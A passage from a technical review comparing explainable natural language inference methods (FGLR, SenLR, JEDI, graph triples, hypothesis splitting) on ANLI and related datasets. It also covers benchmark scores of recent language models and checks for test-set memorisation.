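The results on the other three datasets, ConTRoL, RTE and WNLI, are less favourable to facts. ConTRoL tests reasoning over long passages. RTE consists of short texts, many of them from the news. In WNLI, each premise contains a pronoun that could refer to more than one thing, and the hypothesis states one possible reading. RTE and WNLI have only two labels, "entailment" and "not entailment".

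On ConTRoL, FGLR is 4.6 points behind the ordinary classifier with DeBERTa-base and 3.3 points behind with DeBERTa-large. The facts are a more likely cause than the rules, which don't allow the system to combine facts from different parts of a long passage. SenLR follows the same rules and is level with the ordinary classifier. A generator can also leave more out of a long passage, and a fact list separates details that a sentence keeps together.

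FGLR loses even more on RTE, 4.2 points with the smaller model and 8.4 with the larger. Its main strength is distinguishing neutral pairs from contradictions, which doesn't help on RTE because the two count as one label. It also still tends to treat partial support as entailment, which lowers its accuracy.

WNLI is the exception, with gains of 11.1 and 8.1 points. Suppose the premise is that a trophy didn't fit in a suitcase because it was too big, and the hypothesis is that the trophy was too big. A generator that replaces pronouns with the nouns they refer to may list "The trophy was too big" as a fact. The language model has then already resolved the pronoun, and the classifier only has to match two identical sentences.

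The results with BERT-base support this explanation. FactAI scored 60.8% on WNLI, compared with 55.8% for FGLR, 49.0% for the ordinary BERT classifier and 44.1% for SenLR, which leaves the pronouns in place. FactAI's classifier had no training on facts and received no conditioned facts, so the gain must come from the plain lists. The gain is useful for texts with many ambiguous pronouns, but WNLI is a very small dataset, and FGLR's score on it varied by about three points between training runs.

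### Small training sets

In the 2023 version, Stacey and colleagues also trained the systems on only 1,000 of ANLI's 162,865 training pairs. The table shows the resulting accuracy in per cent.

| Model | ANLI, ordinary classifier | ANLI, FGLR | ConTRoL, ordinary classifier | ConTRoL, FGLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 36.8 | 39.7 | 35.6 | 37.0 |
| DeBERTa-base | 37.9 | 44.2 | 38.1 | 40.3 |
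| DeBERTa-large | 46.8 | 50.5 | 46.5 | 41.7 |

With 1,000 training pairs, the gain for DeBERTa-base is 6.3 points, nearly three times the gain with the full training data. Stacey and colleagues had expected that making the model consider each part of the premise would help it learn more from a limited sample. This is plausible, because an ordinary classifier has to learn which part of a passage matters from the same 1,000 labels. But they didn't test SenLR with 1,000 pairs, so the gain may come from splitting the premise at all rather than from using generated facts.

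The benefit didn't reliably carry over to ConTRoL. The two smaller models improved by amounts that could be due to chance, and DeBERTa-large lost 4.8 points, which is too much for chance to explain.

An accuracy of 44.2% is also too low for almost any practical purpose. Someone with few labelled pairs would do better to train on a large public dataset. In the 2024 version, FGLR with DeBERTa-base scored 47.8% on ConTRoL when trained on ConTRoL's own training set and 49.1% when trained on ANLI. The ordinary classifier trained on ANLI scored 53.7%.

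### Sentences instead of facts

Splitting a premise into sentences takes almost no compute, and a sentence copied from the premise can't contain an invented detail. The accuracy results from Stacey and colleagues give little reason to use generated facts instead. With DeBERTa-base, the sentence-based SenLR is more accurate than the fact-based FGLR on ConTRoL and RTE, whether or not FGLR receives conditioned facts. On ANLI, SenLR is more accurate only when FGLR doesn't receive them.

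A sentence such as "It is published by Sun Media" makes little sense alone. For the 2023 version, Stacey and colleagues tried replacing pronouns with the names they referred to before splitting the premise, but this didn't improve performance, probably because few ANLI labels depend on what a pronoun refers to.

The disadvantage of using sentences is that the explanation is longer. In a typical ANLI premise, the decisive sentence is about a third of the passage, and in a one-sentence premise it is the whole passage. That may be good enough for a news article with short sentences, but it is much less helpful for a contract in which one sentence fills half a page.

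### JEDI: marking facts in one pass

Popovič and Färber published JEDI (Joint Encoder for Decomposition and Inference) in September 2025. It is meant to provide explanations shorter than a sentence without using a generator. It marks each fact as a span of the premise, so every explanation is a quotation.

JEDI builds on DeBERTa and processes the premise and hypothesis together. It produces a list of numbers for each word or part of a word, and another that summarises the whole pair. JEDI first uses this summary to predict a label for the pair, and stops if the label is neutral.

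Otherwise, it estimates how likely a fact is to start at each word, then combines the likely starting points with possible end points to form spans. It represents each span by the numbers for its first and last words, and classifies the span as entailing the hypothesis, contradicting it or neither. The final label depends on both how the spans are formed and how they are classified.

| First prediction for the pair | Verdicts on the spans | Final label |
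|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | At least one span contradicts | Contradiction |
| Entailment | At least one span entails | Entailment |
| Contradiction or entailment | No span agrees with the prediction | Neutral |
| Neutral | JEDI doesn't produce any | Neutral |

JEDI needs no language model to label a new pair, but language models produced its training data, both the generated facts matched to spans and the highlights of the decisive words. Popovič and Färber have released about a million pairs with such highlights, from eight NLI datasets, so other developers can skip part of this work.

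With DeBERTa-large, JEDI scored 65.6% on ANLI, 2.1 points below FGLR and 1.5 above the system that splits the hypothesis into spans. With DeBERTa-base, it trailed FGLR by more, 57.0% to 60.7%. But the larger JEDI beat FGLR on ConTRoL (54.3% to 52.7%) and RTE (87.7% to 82.0%). It also beat the ordinary classifier on WNLI by 4.8 points. JEDI uses no generator, so replacing pronouns may not explain all of FGLR's gain on WNLI.

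On HANS, which tests whether models rely on words shared between the two sentences, JEDI scored 76.9%, compared with 33% for Popovič and Färber's word-marking model and 79.1% for the ordinary DeBERTa-large classifier. JEDI therefore avoids a weakness of word marking but is no more robust than a classifier without explanations. No HANS score is given for FGLR.

### How much JEDI's spans explain

JEDI's first prediction strongly influences the label, because the spans can only confirm that prediction or change it to neutral.

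Popovič and Färber measured what each step contributes. The first prediction alone scored 68.2% on ANLI, about the same as an ordinary classifier. Without that step, the spans scored 59.7%. The complete system scored 65.6%, about six points above the spans, which are its interpretable part, and 2.6 points below the first prediction, which nobody can inspect.

This makes a span from JEDI weaker evidence about the decision than a fact from FGLR. The spans do affect the label, since removing the verdicts on every span that agrees with it changes it to neutral. But a contradicting span can produce a contradiction only if the first prediction agrees. The numbers that represent a span also come from a model that processes the whole premise, so a verdict may depend on words outside the span. When the first prediction is neutral, the reader gets no list of spans to check.

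The first prediction probably helps by preventing one false contradiction from deciding the label, as training does in FGLR. FGLR's label remains a function of the separate verdicts, which makes FGLR better for a user who cares about faithfulness. JEDI suits a user who mainly wants to find the relevant words quickly.

Popovič and Färber also built a version that uses whole sentences instead of learned spans. With DeBERTa-large, it scored 67.9% on ANLI, 57.6% on ConTRoL, 90.6% on RTE and 67.8% on WNLI, never more than 1.1 points below the ordinary classifier. On HANS, it scored 83.1%, four points above the classifier. These results strengthen the case for using sentences, but the explanations have the same limits because this version also begins with a prediction for the whole pair.

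### Replacing the text with a graph

In September 2026, Boufouss and colleagues built a system whose classifier receives triples, such as "girl, CapableOf, play", instead of the original text. The system splits the premise and the hypothesis into short statements, and a language model converts each statement into triples using a fixed set of 28 relations. The system then adds triples of general knowledge from ConceptNet, a public database. The classifier, a small language model trained for the task, chooses the label from the premise, hypothesis and ConceptNet triples.

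In one example, the premise is that two young girls are playing soccer in a park while their coach watches, and the hypothesis is that the children are outdoors. The premise doesn't use the words "children" or "outdoors", but ConceptNet provides the missing facts that a girl is a child and a park is outdoors. These facts are listed separately, so a reader can check them against common sense and check the premise's facts against the passage.

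To measure the cost, Boufouss and colleagues trained the same small model on the original text.

| Test set | Text | Graphs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 91.6% | 89.7% | 1.9 points |
| ANLI R1 | 70.4% | 56.5% | 13.9 points |
| ANLI R2 | 57.2% | 46.2% | 11.0 points |
| ANLI R3 | 55.3% | 46.3% | 9.0 points |

The ANLI figures come from single training runs, but losses this large are unlikely to be chance. Adding about 600,000 training pairs from other datasets raised the ANLI results by only 0.6 points on average, so a lack of data doesn't explain the losses either. The triples can't express many of the details that ANLI hypotheses depend on. "Since 1953" and "in 1953" become the same triple, so the graph for the Parma trolleybuses wouldn't show whether they are still running. There are also no dedicated relations for comparisons (such as one thing being taller than another), beliefs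 or possibilities.

A generated fact can keep all of these because it is an ordinary sentence. The graph system's classifier also reads all the triples at once, so a reader can check everything it received but can't tell which part produced the label. For pairs like ANLI's, the system therefore loses more accuracy than FGLR and explains less. On SNLI, removing the ConceptNet triples made no real difference, but Boufouss and colleagues didn't test this on ANLI, where general knowledge should matter more.

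### Splitting the hypothesis

A developer can instead split the hypothesis into parts and compare each part with the whole premise. *NLI under the Microscope* includes an example in which the premise is that a father and daughter ride a lawn mower down a street, and the hypothesis is that two men cut grass by hand. The parts of the hypothesis include that there are two people, that they are men, and that they cut the grass by hand. The premise contradicts the last two, so the reader can see which parts of the hypothesis are wrong.

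When a system splits the hypothesis, as the 2022 span system does, the default label is entailment instead of neutral. Suppose a hypothesis states that Marina Prior's album came out in 1992 and sold a million copies, but the premise supports only the date. If the list of parts leaves out the sales, the label will wrongly be entailment. Omitting a premise fact usually leads to a neutral label instead, which is a safer mistake. Hypotheses are short, though, so omissions should be less common in them. *NLI under the Microscope* reports a check of 50 SNLI hypotheses in which only one list of parts was incomplete.

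The six language models in that paper lost 2.3 to 8.5 points when they judged parts of hypotheses instead of whole ones. The paper attributes some of this loss to the parts themselves. Some are oddly worded, such as "the thing the person is eating is a sandwich", and some no longer make clear which person or object in the premise they refer to.

*Atomic-SNLI*, from January 2026, uses the same rules with smaller classifiers and reports a loss of only 0.6 to 0.8 points. But splitting could not have caused much loss, because the splitting model left 89.2% of the hypotheses in one piece. It produced about 1.1 facts per hypothesis, while the language model in *NLI under the Microscope* produced about 3.3 from the same kind of hypotheses.

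The loss is much larger for hypotheses that *Atomic-SNLI* did split. The paper presents a training set of about 625,000 single facts, designed to improve judgements of this kind. After training on it, a small DeBERTa model using the strict rules scored 77.1% on hypotheses with two facts and 77.9% on those with three, compared with 88.4% and 89.3% for judging the same hypotheses whole. With three facts, the strict rules found only 21% of the entailments.

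*Atomic-SNLI* therefore recommends adding up the classifier's probabilities for each label across all the facts and choosing the label with the highest total. This method tolerates a single mistake and came closer to the accuracy of classifying the hypothesis as a whole, but didn't match it. It is also harder to follow than giving each fact a definite label, because a confident prediction on one fact can outweigh doubtful predictions on two others.

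### Judging the parts together

A study of images suggests that the problem comes from judging facts separately rather than from splitting a hypothesis into facts. In *Atomic Visual Entailment*, Vethiappan, Soydaner and Wijnholds (2026) had two models that process both images and text decide whether a picture supports a written hypothesis. The models judged the hypothesis as a whole, its facts one at a time, and its facts together in one prompt.

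When the models judged the facts one at a time, they corrected 468 of the errors they had made on the whole hypothesis but introduced 644 new ones, which lowered accuracy by about one percentage point on the 17,901 test pairs. The average loss is small because nearly two thirds of the hypotheses contained a single fact. For hypotheses with two or more facts, separate judgements were less accurate than judging the whole hypothesis. The models were slightly more accurate when they judged the facts together (75.7%) than when they judged the whole hypothesis (75.4%).

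This agrees with the results on text. However, accuracy fell for every method as the number of facts grew, partly because longer hypotheses were more often neutral and neutral pairs were the hardest, so only the difference in accuracy between methods is evidence against separate judgements.

Judging facts together makes the model's decisions harder to explain, because removing one fact no longer has a predictable effect on the label. FGLR still judges each fact separately, but its conditioned fact keeps some of the shared context.

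Vethiappan and colleagues also trained a small program to predict the label from 12 answers that the two models gave with different prompts and ways of presenting the hypothesis. It reached 80.3% accuracy, compared with 76.5% for the best single set of answers. Whole and split hypotheses evidently lead to different mistakes, so combining them helps. But the program chooses the label from patterns in the answers, and Vethiappan and colleagues acknowledge that its individual decisions aren't easy to interpret.

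### What current language models score on ANLI

In 2024, Stacey and colleagues found FGLR competitive with GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2, but that comparison is now out of date. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, tested eight language models on ANLI in November 2026. They gave the models an instruction without worked examples and, except for Grok 4.7, switched off any step-by-step reasoning. The table shows the plain average of the three rounds.

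| Model | ANLI accuracy |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.7, with reasoning | 77.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 75.2% |
| GPT-4o | 71.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 63.6% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 61.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.7% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 55.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 51.4% |

On the same measure, FGLR with DeBERTa-large scores 68.0%. Three of the eight models beat it without any training on ANLI. GPT-4o was already available when the 2024 version appeared. Qwen3.8-27B has public weights, so a developer can run it without sending documents to another company.

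The other five models score lower than FGLR, so a newer model doesn't always beat it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro might do much better with its reasoning switched on. Grok's figure is less certain because it comes from the first 400 items of each task. The test also leaves out the strongest models of late 2026, so the best current score is probably higher than 77.9%.

### Whether the models have memorised the test

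ANLI has been public for years, and a model that saw the test pairs in training could score well without solving them. To look for signs of this, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched an earlier version of OLMo's public training data for 13-word sequences from the test pairs. They found the premises of 72% of the pairs in R1 and 71% in R2.

The premises in those rounds come from Wikipedia, which almost every language model learns from. Knowing a premise doesn't reveal the label, which also depends on the hypothesis. The search found long hypotheses in only 1 to 4% of cases. However, it could have missed reworded or reformatted copies, and it can't show what the other companies' models learned from.

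The researchers then damaged the test pairs, for example by deleting every noun, to see whether models handled the damage better when they had probably seen the passage before. Only seven of 80 comparisons showed a clear difference between seen and unseen passages, and these went in both directions. Chance alone would produce about four. So familiarity with the passage didn't help the models handle missing words.

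Deleting the nouns from ANLI left the seven models that answered without reasoning with only 14 to 29% of their performance above the level of guessing. Guessing gives 33%, so a model that fell from 73% to 43% would have kept a quarter. On MNLI, an older dataset whose hypotheses contain more clues to the label, the same models kept 36 to 70%. This suggests that good ANLI scores depend more on the content of the texts than on superficial clues.

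Neither result shows directly whether the scores on undamaged ANLI pairs are too high. A model could have memorised a pair and still fail to recognise it without its nouns. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also tested the models on 368 new pairs based on recent Wikipedia text. Two other language models had written the hypotheses for 316 of them, and every tested model labelled at least 93% of those correctly. This shows that the models can do NLI on pairs they have never seen, but the new pairs are much easier than ANLI's. A convincing test would need new pairs as hard as those in R3.

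Qwen3.8-27B is about seven points more accurate than FGLR. Memorised answers could explain a lead that large only if there were many of them, and nothing in these tests suggests that they do.

### When generated facts are worth their cost

Asking a language model for the labels directly also takes no more requests than the version of FGLR with the best result. For a passage with five hypotheses, the direct approach takes five requests. FGLR needs one request for the fact list and five for the conditioned facts, followed by about 28 runs of its classifier. The classifier is small and needs little compute, but a developer who already sends each pair to a strong language model could ask it for the label instead.

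Leaving out the conditioned facts reduces the number of requests to one per passage, but it also removes FGLR's advantage over sentences, which need no requests. Generated facts are therefore hard to justify on accuracy and cost alone, at least for passages like ANLI's.

A better classifier would raise FGLR's accuracy, but probably wouldn't make it more accurate than the ordinary classifier again. FGLR beat the ordinary classifier with BERT-base and DeBERTa-base but not with DeBERTa-large. If that pattern continues, FGLR built on a current model would be more accurate than the original but slightly less accurate than the same model given the whole premise. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but these results give no reason to expect the opposite.

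The case for a plain fact list is strongest when many people will check many claims against the same document, such as an insurance policy or a set of safety rules. One list can serve hundreds of hypotheses, so the cost per claim is tiny, and a person can correct the list once before anyone uses it. If the document's sentences are long, the facts also give a much shorter explanation than SenLR could. The developer would still need to test the system on such documents first, because FGLR lost a lot of accuracy on ConTRoL's long passages.
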